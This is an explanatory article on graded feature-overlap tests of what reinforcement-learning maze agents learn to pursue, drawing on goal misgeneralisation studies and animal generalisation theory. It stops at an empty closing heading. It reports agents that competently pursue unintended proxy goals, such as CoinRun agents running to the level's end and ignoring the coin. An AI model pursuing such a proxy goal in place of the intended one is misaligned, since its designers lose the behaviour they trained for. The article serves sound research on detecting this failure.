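# Graded feature-overlap tests of generalisation in reinforcement-learning agents

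## The question and the maze experiment that raised it

A graded feature-overlap test is a behavioural test of what a trained agent has learned to pursue. Researchers train the agent to reach one object, such as a yellow line in a maze. They then replace it with others that share all, some or none of its features, such as a yellow gem, a red line, a white line and a blue gem. How the agent's pursuit changes as the objects share fewer features is evidence about what it learned. Psychologists have long run tests of this kind on animals. Researchers have only recently used them on artificial agents, and most of the evidence so far comes from small maze games.

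### Learning from pixels

Reinforcement learning trains a program (the agent) by reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and it occasionally receives a reward. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Nobody describes the goal to the agent, so it learns only from the observations and rewards.

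The maze experiments go back to Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In the game called Maze, a mouse moves up, down, left or right to find a piece of cheese. Software generates the mazes, which range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. A level is one maze with a particular layout and contents. Researchers train the agent on one set of levels and test it on new ones, because agents can memorise the levels they train on. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets, and their games required as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

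A new level like those in training only tests whether the agent can still find its way. The tests relevant here also change the objects, so that the agent faces something outside its training distribution.

### What yellow looks like to an agent

An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue, with a value between 0 and 255 at every pixel. A 64 × 64 Procgen image is therefore a block of 12,288 numbers, none of which stands for yellow. Pure yellow on a screen is full red and full green with no blue, or (255, 255, 0). The agent receives only this mixture, which a person sees as one colour without conscious access to its parts. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a listener for whom the note D would be nothing more than C and E sounding at once.

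Two objects that look quite different to a person can thus be half the same to the agent. A red line, (255, 0, 0), is identical to a yellow line in the red channel and missing from the green one. With a green line it is the other way round. A white line, (255, 255, 255), matches yellow in both of yellow's channels and is bright in blue as well. Channel overlap is the number of channels in which both the test object and the trained object are lit:

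| Colour | Red, green, blue | Overlap with yellow | Overlap with white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 255, 255, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| White | 255, 255, 255 | 2 | 3 |
| Red | 255, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0, 255, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyan | 0, 255, 255 | 1 | 2 |
| Purple | 255, 0, 255 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 255 | 0 | 1 |
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count leaves out channels in which both objects are dark. This makes sense on a black background, where a dark channel holds no trace of the object, but it is still a choice that affects the comparison. Blue is off in both red and yellow, and if that counted as a match, red and white would be equally similar to yellow, each matching it in two of three channels.

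### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent in a new setting can fail by losing its skill and getting stuck or wandering, or by using its skill to pursue a goal its designer did not intend. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one experiment, they trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

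Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path under a mixture of policies that each seek some goal, and p_dev(τ) its probability under a mixture of arbitrary rules for turning observations into actions. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the test is low but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The comparison worked well in a small gridworld, where it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked straight to the wrong cell was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that had lost its way. But Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and the maze studies use episode length as a much simpler sign of competence.

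Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They add the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability. They also explain how the problem can arise even when the reward is entirely correct. Several goals can fit the same training behaviour, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its design and training make easier to learn) and on chance, such as the random initial weights. Their definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or desire to reach it. Words like "pursue" and "prefer" are best read in this behavioural sense throughout the maze work.

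### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues first posted their work in 2021 and published it in 2022. In one of their Maze experiments, they replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and placed it randomly in each maze, so the agent could not learn to seek a position instead of the object. Their standard training run covered 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They then tested the trained agent in mazes where a yellow gem and a red diagonal line replaced the yellow line. The gem matched the original object in colour and the red line matched it in shape, so the agent could not follow both features at once.

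The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 episodes, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. Occasionally it got stuck in a corner. Langosco and colleagues interpreted the result as generalisation by colour rather than shape. They classed it as "observation ambiguity", their term for cases in which several visible features identify the goal during training but no longer appear together in the test. They were careful about calling it a failure. It is one only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than gems, and the training reward is consistent with either.

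The margin of error for 102 episodes is about six percentage points either way, so the random choice of mazes does not explain the 89%. The exclusion is a bigger concern because it is one-sided. Langosco and colleagues describe no matching exclusion for mazes in which the gem blocked the way to the line, where the agent would touch the gem first whichever object it was seeking. The agent also could not see some of the red lines, because they disappeared when the software shrank the image. The agent probably did favour the gem, but the 89% may well overstate how strongly.

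Later experiments have cast more doubt on the interpretation than on the number itself. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that changing only the random seed can change the preference. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used a different maze with other shapes and found that shape tends to drive generalisation more strongly than colour. The claim that agents prefer colour to shape is best treated as an early interpretation of results from one pair of objects.

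### Why one pair is not enough

Two broad hypotheses describe what the agent could have learned. Under *feature matching*, it responds to an object because the object shares one or more features with the trained one, even if others differ. Under *exact matching*, it responds only when all the features of the trained object are present together.

The gem result already counts against exact matching of whole objects. The maze contained no yellow line, so an exact matcher would have had no target and should have reached the gem and the red line about equally often, by accident. The result doesn't show how the agent matches colour, though, because several different rules would lead it to the gem. An agent that responds to anything bright in the green channel would choose the gem, because the red line is dark there. So would an agent that responds only where red and green are both bright, which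 is an exact match for yellow. An agent that adds up its matches would compare two channels for the gem with one channel and a shape for the line, and would also choose the gem as long as shape counts for less than a channel. Only an agent that relies on the red channel alone would differ, since both objects are bright there and something else would have to determine its choice.

More training of the same kind would not help to tell these goals apart. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise the reason in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A proxy goal is one that calls for much the same behaviour in training as the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level gives no training signal against the proxy, however often the agent plays it. They prove that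 if the proportion of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere can still count as well trained. That proportion is zero in the yellow-line mazes, because each maze holds a single object and the agent takes the same corridors whether its goal is "go to the line", "go to the yellow thing" or "go to the thing that is bright in green".

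The test therefore has to distinguish an agent that needs all three colour channels together from one that adds them up, and a series of partial matches can do this better than a single pair. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. Among other tests, they set a red line, a yellow line and a white line in turn against a white gem. The line's shape stays the same, while its colour matches the trained object in one, two and then all three channels. An agent that needs all three channels together should pursue the red and yellow lines equally, and the white line more. An agent that adds up channels should pursue the line more at each step.

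A series like this is a *graded probe*, a set of test objects that share progressively fewer, or more, features with the trained object. (It is unrelated to the linear probe, a classifier that researchers fit to a network's activations.) A climb in response along the series does not by itself prove that agents match features. An object lit in more channels is also easier to see, and an average over many agents can rise smoothly even if each agent responds all or nothing to a single channel.

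### Measuring preference and competence

The simplest measure of pursuit is the *preference share*, the fraction of test episodes in which the agent reaches one object before the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek computed it for each agent over the same 1,000 unseen levels. Their mazes measured 5 × 5 cells and had no dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. An episode ended when the agent touched either object.

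An agent with a complete preference for one object scores below 100% because it sometimes steps on the other object on its way. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an agent in mazes that held a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treat 80% as full preference for one object, 20% as full preference for the other, and 50% as no preference. A share clearly above 80% needs another explanation, and they suggest avoidance. Certain agents that had trained on a red line may have treated blue and green lines as walls.

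The 20% figure comes from one agent in one small maze and would presumably change with the maze's size and layout. The 89% from the original experiment cannot be compared with the 80% ceiling, because the mazes in that experiment were mostly much larger and the count had already excluded some accidental contacts.

Invisible objects had already been useful as a control in CoinRun. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, and without a control those collisions look like a weak interest in coins. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often their agents would miss it by chance, and found that they missed the visible coin slightly less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds, their agents earned nearly identical rewards with and without a visible coin, which suggests that they collected it only by accident.

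Preference share also has to be read alongside a measure of capability, because even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, and its preference share is presumably near 50%. The *capability measure* is the mean episode length, which distinguishes a random agent from one that navigates well but has no preference between the objects. In the 5 × 5 mazes, a trained agent takes about 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random one about 96. A share of 50% therefore indicates indifference only when the mean is close to 4 steps, since an agent that averages 96 is lost and its choices are not evidence about features. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the mean can mislead, because an agent that solves more than half of the levels perfectly and gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this happen.

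In these small mazes, almost every episode ends at one of the two objects. This makes exact matching hard to detect, because its clearest sign would be an agent that walks past both. Brown and Young allow for this by recording a third outcome, the share of episodes that run to the 200-step limit without the agent reaching either object.

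## What each account of generalisation predicts

A preference share is evidence about learning only if a theory predicts what it should be. The theories come from experiments on animals, many of them pigeons that pecked at lit keys for grain. The animals usually responded gradually less as the test stimulus became less like the trained one. However, the slope of this decline depended heavily on the training, and some of the smooth slopes were produced by averaging.

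### Pigeons, colours and tones

Guttman and Kalish (1956) rewarded pigeons with grain for pecking a key lit with a single colour, such as a yellowish green with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm). They gave the grain only occasionally, so the birds kept pecking long after it stopped. They used that time to show the birds other wavelengths repeatedly. The birds pecked most at the trained wavelength, and less the further a wavelength was from it. Psychologists call the curve of pecking against wavelength a generalisation gradient.

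Before Guttman and Kalish's work, generalisation gradients were averages over groups of animals, and Razran complained in 1949 that nobody had demonstrated one in a single subject. Guttman and Kalish responded with gradients from individual birds, as Collins (1974) recounts in *Generalization and Decision Theory*. Honig and Urcuioli reviewed the 25 years of experiments that followed.

Jenkins and Harrison (1960) found that the slope of the gradient depends on what the animal has had to tell apart. Pigeons trained to peck with a tone always on later pecked at much the same rate whatever its frequency, but those trained with periods of tone and grain alternating with silent periods without grain pecked most at frequencies close to the trained one. Rudolph and Van Houten (1977), in *Auditory stimulus control in pigeons*, repeated the training with a constant 1,000 Hz tone and again found shallow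 gradients when the key was lit. Birds trained and tested in total darkness produced steeper gradients, apparently because there was no light on the key to keep the tone from gaining control over the pecking.

A maze agent trained with one object per maze has to tell a white line from the floor and the walls, but never from a white gem or a yellow line. If it later ignores shape, this may be because colour was enough to find the goal in training, much as the lit key was enough for the pigeons.

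Hanson (1959) trained pigeons to peck for grain at 550 nm and also showed each of four groups one unrewarded wavelength (555, 560, 570 or 590 nm). This produced steeper gradients than training on 550 nm alone. It also moved the peak away from the unrewarded wavelength, so that birds pecked more at a wavelength they had never seen than at the one that had earned them grain. This effect is called *peak shift*.

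Kenneth Spence's theory, published in the 1930s, accounts for peak shift. Reward raises the value of stimuli near the rewarded one, non-reward lowers the value of stimuli near the unrewarded one, and the sum is highest beyond the rewarded stimulus, on the side away from the unrewarded one. A rival explanation is that the birds learned a relation, "peck the greener one". *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* treats peak shift as a good way to distinguish the two explanations, because theories based on physical features readily predict it and it appears when circumstances hinder the use of rules. Spence's theory also predicts no shift when there is an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one, because their effects should cancel. The experiments in *When time matters* used this arrangement and found no shift.

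Peak shift matters for a graded probe because it means the trained object may not draw the strongest response. Spence's theory does not predict a shift after training in single-object mazes, because they contain no unrewarded object. A researcher who adds decoys to the training mazes should allow for a shift.

### Adding up feature values

On the *elemental account*, each feature gains its own value and the values add up. Its standard formula comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972 as a model of classical conditioning. After each trial, the value of every feature i that was present changes by

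ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

Here V_i is the feature's current value, α_i its *salience* (how strongly it drives learning relative to other features) and β a learning rate that depends on the reward. λ is the total value that the reward can support, and ΣV is the summed value of all the features present. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward and what the features together already predicted, and learning stops when this gap reaches zero.

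Suppose an agent trains on a white object and its features are the three lit colour channels. Let λ be 1 and let αβ be 0.1 for each channel. On the first trial the values are all zero, the error is 1, and each channel gains 0.1. On the second trial the channels together predict 0.3, the error is 0.7, and each gains 0.07. The values keep rising in smaller steps until they add up to 1, so each channel ends at 1/3. A red object, which keeps one channel, should produce a response of 1/3, and a yellow object, which keeps two, should produce 2/3.

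Those fractions assume that the features are equally salient. Features that train together from zero divide the total in proportion to their α. If red is twice as salient as green and blue, it ends with 1/2 and the others with 1/4 each. The series produced by taking channels away then depends on the order of removal. A red object draws 1/2 and a green one 1/4, although each shares one channel with white, so counting shared channels would not predict the difference.

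Training history also matters. Suppose the agent trains on red objects until red alone is worth 1, and only then on white ones. Red already predicts the whole reward, so the error is zero and green and blue gain no value. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Pearce and Hall (1980) offered a different explanation in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*. They proposed that a stimulus loses its capacity for further learning once the animal accurately predicts its consequences. Under either explanation, an agent can reach white objects reliably even though some of their features have little value for it.

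Theorists choose what counts as a feature. McLaren and Mackintosh represent a stimulus as a graded pattern of activity over many small units, and tie the similarity of two stimuli to the proportion of units they share. Soto and Wasserman, in *Error-Driven Learning in Visual Categorization and Object Recognition*, combine common elements with a learning rule driven by prediction error. Their model reproduces many results on how animals sort photographs of real objects, which are hard to break down into a list of features. So evidence that an agent does not add up three colour channels would not refute the elemental account in general, because a neural network might add up features that no researcher has named.

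Simple addition fails on one kind of problem. Animals can learn to respond to a light alone and to a tone alone, but to withhold the response when the two occur together. If the light and the tone each have a value of 1, the pair has a value of 2, and no two positive values add up to zero. An elemental model can solve this by adding a unit that is active only when the light and tone occur together, and giving it a value of −2.

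### Comparing whole objects

On the *configural account*, value attaches to the whole object and spreads to others by overall similarity. John Pearce set this out in *A Model for Stimulus Generalization in Pavlovian Conditioning* (1987). When all features are equally salient, his measure of the similarity of objects A and B is

S(A, B) = (shared features / features of A) × (shared features / features of B)

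The response to a new object is the sum, over all trained objects, of each trained object's value multiplied by its similarity to the new object. A red object's only feature is one of a white object's three, so their similarity is 1/1 × 1/3 = 1/3. A yellow object's two features are both among white's three, so their similarity is 2/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. An agent that has learned a value of 1 for white should therefore respond to red with 1/3 and to yellow with 2/3, as the elemental account also predicts.

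The theory can account for the light and the tone. The light's only feature is one of the pair's two, so the similarity between the light and the pair is 1/2. The same holds for the tone. The light and the tone share no features. If the animal learns a value of 2 for each stimulus alone and −2 for the pair, its response to the light is 2 + 1/2 × (−2) = 1, and its response to the pair is −2 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2 = 0. Pearce later applied the theory to other results, including blocking and the effects of combining stimuli learned separately.

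The configural account and exact matching both concern whole objects, but of these two, only the configural account predicts a graded response to partial matches. A response that increases across a series of partial matches is therefore no evidence that an agent has separate values for separate features.

### Distance and brightness

Shepard (1987) described similarity as distance in a psychological space, where stimuli lie close together if an animal readily extends what it has learned about one to the other. He proposed that the tendency to generalise falls exponentially with distance:

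g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance between the trained stimulus and the new one, and k determines how steeply generalisation falls with distance. Distance is measured in a straight line or, where the dimensions are perceptually separate, by adding the differences along each dimension. The law concerns stimuli that the animal can tell apart. For example, a bird that has eaten one earthworm can see that the next is slightly different, and has to guess whether it is also food.

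To apply the law to colour channels, a researcher has to assume that the agent's psychological space resembles the red, green and blue grids, which may not be true. Under that assumption, if distance is the number of channels that change, white is 1 away from yellow and 2 away from red. If the response to yellow is 2/3, the law predicts a response to red of 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, compared with 0.33 on the elemental and configural accounts. It also predicts a response of about 0.30 to an unlit object, which has no channel in common with white. This is hard to believe in a maze, where an unlit object on a black floor is invisible.

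The exponential shape is disputed. In 2000 Ken Cheng reported exponential gradients in honeybees that had learned where to find sugar water. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed data from insects to humans and concluded that bell-shaped Gaussian curves fit better when a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation. Tests can distinguish the two curves only if they include half-lit channels. A Gaussian falls with the square of the straight-line distance, and when every channel is either 0 (fully dark) or 1 (fully lit), that square equals the number of changed channels, so the Gaussian and the exponential give identical series.

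Changes in intensity follow a different pattern. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that responses along an intensity dimension often keep rising past the trained value, so that a stronger stimulus draws more responses than the familiar one. No theory in which similarity alone governs the response can explain this, because nothing is more similar to the trained stimulus than itself. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, replace similarity with overlap, the sum over all receptors of the activity that one stimulus causes multiplied by the activity that the other causes:

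a·b = Σ a_i b_i = ½ (‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − d²)

The lengths ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ stand for the intensities of the two stimuli, and d is the straight-line distance between them. When every channel is fully lit or fully dark, the overlap is the number of channels lit in both stimuli, which is called channel overlap in the maze work. An object at half brightness in red, however, has an overlap of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with itself and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with the fully bright version, so an agent trained on the dim object should pursue the bright one more strongly than the dim one.

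Stimulus intensity can affect how animals respond. Herring gulls generally preferred the lighter of two grey dummy eggs, though not reliably when the lighter one was pure white. The direction of the effect depends on experience. When experimenters rewarded rats for responding to a noise of 78 decibels but not to one of 87, the rats responded more as the noise grew quieter, and rats with the opposite training responded more as it grew louder. If an agent's pursuit rises with the number of lit channels, total brightness could therefore be the cause, and the overlap formula has no separate term to distinguish brightness from matching.

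### Removing features and adding them

After training on white, the elemental and configural accounts predict the same responses to yellow and red. They also agree for any test object that keeps m of the trained object's n equally salient features and adds no others. The elemental response is m/n, and the configural response is m/n × m/m, which also equals m/n. Tests that only remove features therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, however many agents a researcher trains.

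Adding features can. After training on red, red is worth 1 and green is worth nothing. A yellow object is red with green added, so the elemental response is 1 + 0 = 1, the same as to red itself. Its configural response is only half as strong, because the shared channel is all of the red object but half of the yellow one. White makes the gap wider still:

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in channels | Elemental | Configural | Exponential distance |
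|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Yellow | Blue removed | 2/3 | 2/3 | g |
| White | Red | Green and blue removed | 1/3 | 1/3 | g² |
| Red | Yellow | Green added | 1 | 1/2 | g |
| Red | White | Green and blue added | 1 | 1/3 | g² |
| Yellow | Cyan | Red removed, blue added | 1/2 | 1/4 | g² |

In the last column, g is the fraction of the response that remains after one channel changes. The distance and configural measures are both symmetrical, so they predict that adding a channel reduces the response as much as removing one. Only the elemental account predicts a difference, because removing a feature removes its value, while a new feature has no value to add.

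Adding features also has a practical advantage. The formulas predict strengths of response, and a further rule is needed to turn these into preference shares. While that rule is unknown, a prediction of 0.44 rather than 0.33 is hard to test. The comparison after training on red requires only the order of the response strengths. If a red line and a yellow line appear in the same maze, an agent that adds values should have no preference between them, while a configural agent, or one whose response falls with distance, should prefer the red line.

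The elemental account predicts no preference only if green has a value of zero. If the walls of the training mazes were lit in green, the agent might have learned that green marks places it cannot enter, which would give green a negative value. An elemental agent would then prefer the red line, as a configural agent would. An elemental model could also produce the configural result if lighting green weakened the activity of the units that respond to red. A reduced response after a feature is added therefore supports the configural account less strongly than an undiminished response counts against it.

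Adding units for pairs of channels makes an elemental learner sensitive to combinations of features, but does not change the prediction for red-trained agents. Suppose the learner has one unit for each channel and one for each pair, all equally salient. White activates all six units, yellow activates three and red activates one. After training on white, the responses to yellow and red are 1/2 and 1/6, a steeper fall than without the pair units. After training on red, only the red unit has any value. Yellow activates that unit, so it still produces the full response of 1.

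Two other designs separate the accounts by changing the training. One rewards the agent for reaching red objects in some mazes and green objects in others, then tests it on yellow, which combines the two. The elemental account predicts a response of 1 + 1 = 2, twice the response to either trained colour, while the configural account predicts 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Animals often respond more to such a combination than to its parts, as the elemental account predicts, but Collins describes an analysis by Weiss that attributes this effect to the training. In the experiments that found it, the absence of both stimuli had signalled that no reward was available. When one stimulus appeared alone, the absence of the other therefore reduced the response, and presenting both removed that reduction. The effect did not occur in studies without such unrewarded periods. An empty corridor also brings a maze agent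 no reward, so stronger pursuit of yellow could have the same explanation.

The other design adds a decoy to the training mazes. If yellow objects bring a reward and red ones do not, the elemental rule drives the value of the red channel to 0 and that of the green channel to 1, so a green object should draw as strong a response as a yellow one. On the configural account, the value of yellow settles at 4/3 and that of red at −2/3, and the response to green is 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3. Without the decoy, both accounts predict a response of 1/2 to green. As in Jenkins and Harrison's experiments with tones, the training contrast determines which feature controls the response.

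### The averaging problem

All these predictions concern a single learner, while published curves are usually averages. Migler (1964), in *Effects of Averaging Data During Stimulus Generalization*, showed with two rats that an average can mislead. The rats pressed one key and then another for food. They had to wait at least six seconds between presses when a clicker ran at 2.5 clicks a second, but could press the second key at once when it ran at 45.8. After weeks of training, Migler tested six click rates in between. The median waiting time changed smoothly with the click rate, as in a textbook generalisation gradient.

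At every intermediate click rate, however, each rat's individual waits were a mixture of short and long ones, with hardly any of medium length. The click rate changed only the proportions of the mixture. Migler concluded that the gradient came entirely from averaging different behaviours.

These averages were over trials within one rat, so testing animals individually, as Razran had asked, would not have prevented the error. Collins found much the same in pigeons that pecked at coloured keys. The birds spent less of their time pecking at colours other than the trained one, but their pace while pecking hardly changed.

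Some gradients exist in an individual's behaviour and are not produced by averaging. Animals that had learned an accelerating pattern of responses to a vertical line and a steady rate to a horizontal one responded to the tilts between with patterns of intermediate shape. Those shapes appeared mainly within single presentations and did not come from mixing the two trained patterns. Researchers can tell whether a gradient is of this kind only by looking at the data before averaging them.

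In maze experiments, the same problem arises across agents. The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose that agents train on a white line and ignore shape completely. In the test, they choose between a white gem and a line that is red, yellow or white (one, two or three lit colour channels). Accidental contact keeps every preference share between 0.20 and 0.80, as in the 5 × 5 mazes.

Suppose each agent relies on a single channel, determined by the random seed, with every channel equally likely. If the line is lit in that channel, the agent cannot distinguish it from the gem and reaches the line first in 50% of episodes. If the line is dark in that channel, the agent always heads for the gem and reaches the line first only by accident, in 20% of episodes.

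| Agents | Red line | Yellow line | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use red only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Use green only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Use blue only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the three kinds | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The mean rises in equal steps, but no individual agent in the table does. Two kinds of agent respond all or nothing, and the third doesn't respond to the series.

In a comparison population, every agent adds up channels. If each lit channel is worth 1, and the probability of heading for the line follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^D), where D is the gem's value minus the line's, then D is 2 for the red line, 1 for the yellow line and 0 for the white line. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50. To allow for accidental contact, each probability p is converted to a share of 0.20 + 0.60p, which gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.50.

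An experimenter could not confidently distinguish this series from 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, because nobody knows in advance what value each channel has in the choice. With a value of 0.8 per channel instead of 1, the adding agents score 0.30, 0.39 and 0.50. The exponential distance account fits equally well, because if agents choose objects in proportion to their strength of response, and each missing channel multiplies that strength by e^(−1), the choice probabilities exactly match the logistic curve with a value of 1 per channel.

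The spread of shares across agents distinguishes the two populations, because chance moves an agent's share by only one or two percentage points over 1,000 test levels. If every agent adds channels equally, the shares for the red line should all be close to 0.27. If each agent relies on one channel, about a third of the shares should be near 0.50 and two thirds near 0.20, with almost none near the mean of 0.30. A broad distribution without separate clusters would suggest that agents add channels but weight them differently. Green and blue lines provide a further check, because an agent that relies on green should be indifferent between the gem and any line lit in green, and should choose the gem over every other line.

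Even one agent's share is an average over mazes. An agent might go to the nearer object in half the levels and follow its colour preference in the other half. If it prefers the blue channel, it would score about 0.35 against a yellow line, almost the same as an agent that adds channels. Sorting the levels by how far away each object was would distinguish the two. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly in *How do we generalize?* that successful generalisation in human and animal behaviour should not be equated with any particular mechanism, since learners with quite different memories of their training can produce it.

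### What an exact matcher would do

In the same tests, an agent that seeks only an exact match for the white line should choose it over the white gem and score about 0.80. When the gem is paired with a red or yellow line instead, both objects match the target only partly, so the agent should show no preference or fail to finish the episode.

A weaker form of exact matching concerns colour only. An agent that needs all three channels but ignores shape takes the white gem as a perfect match, so its shares for the red and yellow lines should both fall to 0.20:

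| Rule that every agent follows | Red line | Yellow line | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up channels, ignores shape | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Needs all three channels, ignores shape | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Needs the complete white line | 0.50 or unfinished | 0.50 or unfinished | 0.80 |

Episode length should distinguish the complete matcher, which scores 0.50 for red and yellow, from an agent that scores the same because it accepts both objects. The complete matcher's episodes should be longer because it reaches either object only by wandering or searching. Long episodes could also mean that it can no longer navigate, so the same agent needs a test with the white line present. If its episodes are short in that test, it can still navigate, and its earlier episodes were long because it didn't treat either near miss as a goal.

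An agent that accepts only an exact match can still produce graded scores if it sometimes misidentifies objects. Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade argued in 1946 that gradients in general arise because animals fail to distinguish the test stimulus from the trained one, not because learned value spreads between them. Suppose that an agent accepts only the complete white line as its goal, but mistakes a yellow line for it in 30% of episodes, a red line in 10% and the gem in none. Its scores would still rise along the series, from 0.53 for the red line to 0.59 for the yellow and 0.80 for the white.

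Image noise is unlikely to cause such mistakes, because a yellow pixel and a white one differ by the full 255 in the blue channel. The network may still discard that difference, particularly if training never required it to keep the blue channel separate from the others. A researcher could train the agent further with yellow lines as unrewarded decoys and measure how quickly it learns to ignore them. Rapid learning would suggest that the agent could already tell the two lines apart, although the extra training might have taught it the distinction.

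## How to build a graded test and what can spoil it

The objects in a graded test should differ in the features the researcher means to vary, and in nothing else the agent can use. This is hard because objects that look well matched to a person may not match in the small image the agent receives. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found several unintended differences between the objects in the original maze and rebuilt it to remove them. Their account of these problems is the most useful guide to designing such a test.

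### Choosing the objects

The trained object determines how long the series can be. A white line can lose its colour channels in three steps, a yellow line in two and a red line in one. White gives the longest series, but every colour visible on a black background shares at least one channel with it. With a yellow line, a visible test object can have zero overlap, as a blue gem shares neither its shape nor its colour channels. Red suits tests that add channels, which are the ones that separate the elemental and configural accounts. A thorough study would train a group of agents on each of the three.

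Researchers should also remove the channels in every order. The series white, yellow, red is one of six that lead from three lit channels to one. An agent that relies on the red channel alone responds equally to all three of these colours, but its response collapses at the first step of the series white, cyan, blue, which removes red first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made such comparisons possible by drawing their line and gem in all eight pure colours.

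Shape is harder to grade, because a line and a gem have no obvious parts to count. Brown and Young treat each shape as a feature that is either present or absent. They never used green, the circle or the hollow diamond for a goal in training, so their 24 test objects include some that combine a trained feature with a completely unfamiliar one, and some whose colour and shape are both unfamiliar.

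### Pairing the objects

The simplest design sets every object in the series against the same competitor, such as a white gem. However, a strong competitor can hide a gradient. The earlier calculation assumed that the agent chooses with some randomness. Suppose instead that it adds up channels and always heads for the object with the higher total. It would head for the white gem over either a red line or a yellow line, so both lines would score 20%. An agent that needs all three channels would produce the same scores. Pairing the red line with the yellow line distinguishes the two agents. The adding agent should reach the yellow line first in about 80% of episodes, and the other agent should have no preference.

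If every pair is tested, the researcher doesn't have to choose a competitor and can place all the objects on one scale, but the test requires many more episodes. Brown and Young's 24 objects form 276 pairs, so at 100 episodes per pair each agent must complete 27,600.

A test that presents objects in pairs cannot show how strongly an agent responds to one object on its own. *Cue-conflict* tests of image classifiers, which use pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface texture of another, have the same problem. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier may follow one feature in such a conflict because it is more salient, and still depend heavily on the other in ordinary pictures. They therefore suppress one feature at a time and measure how far accuracy falls. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with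 Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also distinguishes the feature that dominates in a conflict from the features that normal recognition depends on. The protocol in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) includes both images in which the two cues conflict and images in which one cue is weak or missing.

The equivalent in a maze is to test each partial match alone as well as in pairs. An agent might reach a red line in four steps when it is the only object present, yet choose a yellow gem whenever both are there. Testing only the pair would suggest that the agent had learned nothing about red lines.

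### Adding controls

Four control tests help with interpreting the rest:

| Control | Expected result for a competent agent | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No visible object | Long episodes | The agent has an efficient way of searching |
| Trained object and an invisible one | Short episodes, with some accidental contacts | The agent has lost its skill in the test mazes |
| Trained object and an unrelated new one | Strong preference for the trained object | Novelty or visibility attracts the agent |
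| Two copies of the trained object | Short episodes and an even split | A second object confuses the agent, or the positions are unbalanced |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran the test with two black objects on a black background, so that neither was visible. Some agents still reached one of them in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random. The researchers do not know how. An episode of 38 steps is therefore weak evidence that an agent has recognised anything, and each agent needs its own baseline.

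Researchers should also run the invisible-object test for every agent, because an agent that stays near the walls may touch unwanted objects at a different rate from one that cuts across the maze.

The unrelated object is most informative when it is alone or paired with a partial match. If an agent trained on a yellow line heads for a solitary blue gem as quickly as for a red line, its pursuit of the red line may have nothing to do with the shared channel. Mazes with two copies of the trained object test whether the mere presence of a second object disrupts an agent trained in mazes with only one, where it never had to choose. One of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a white line lost much of its ability to navigate when the maze held two white lines.

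### Recording the outcome

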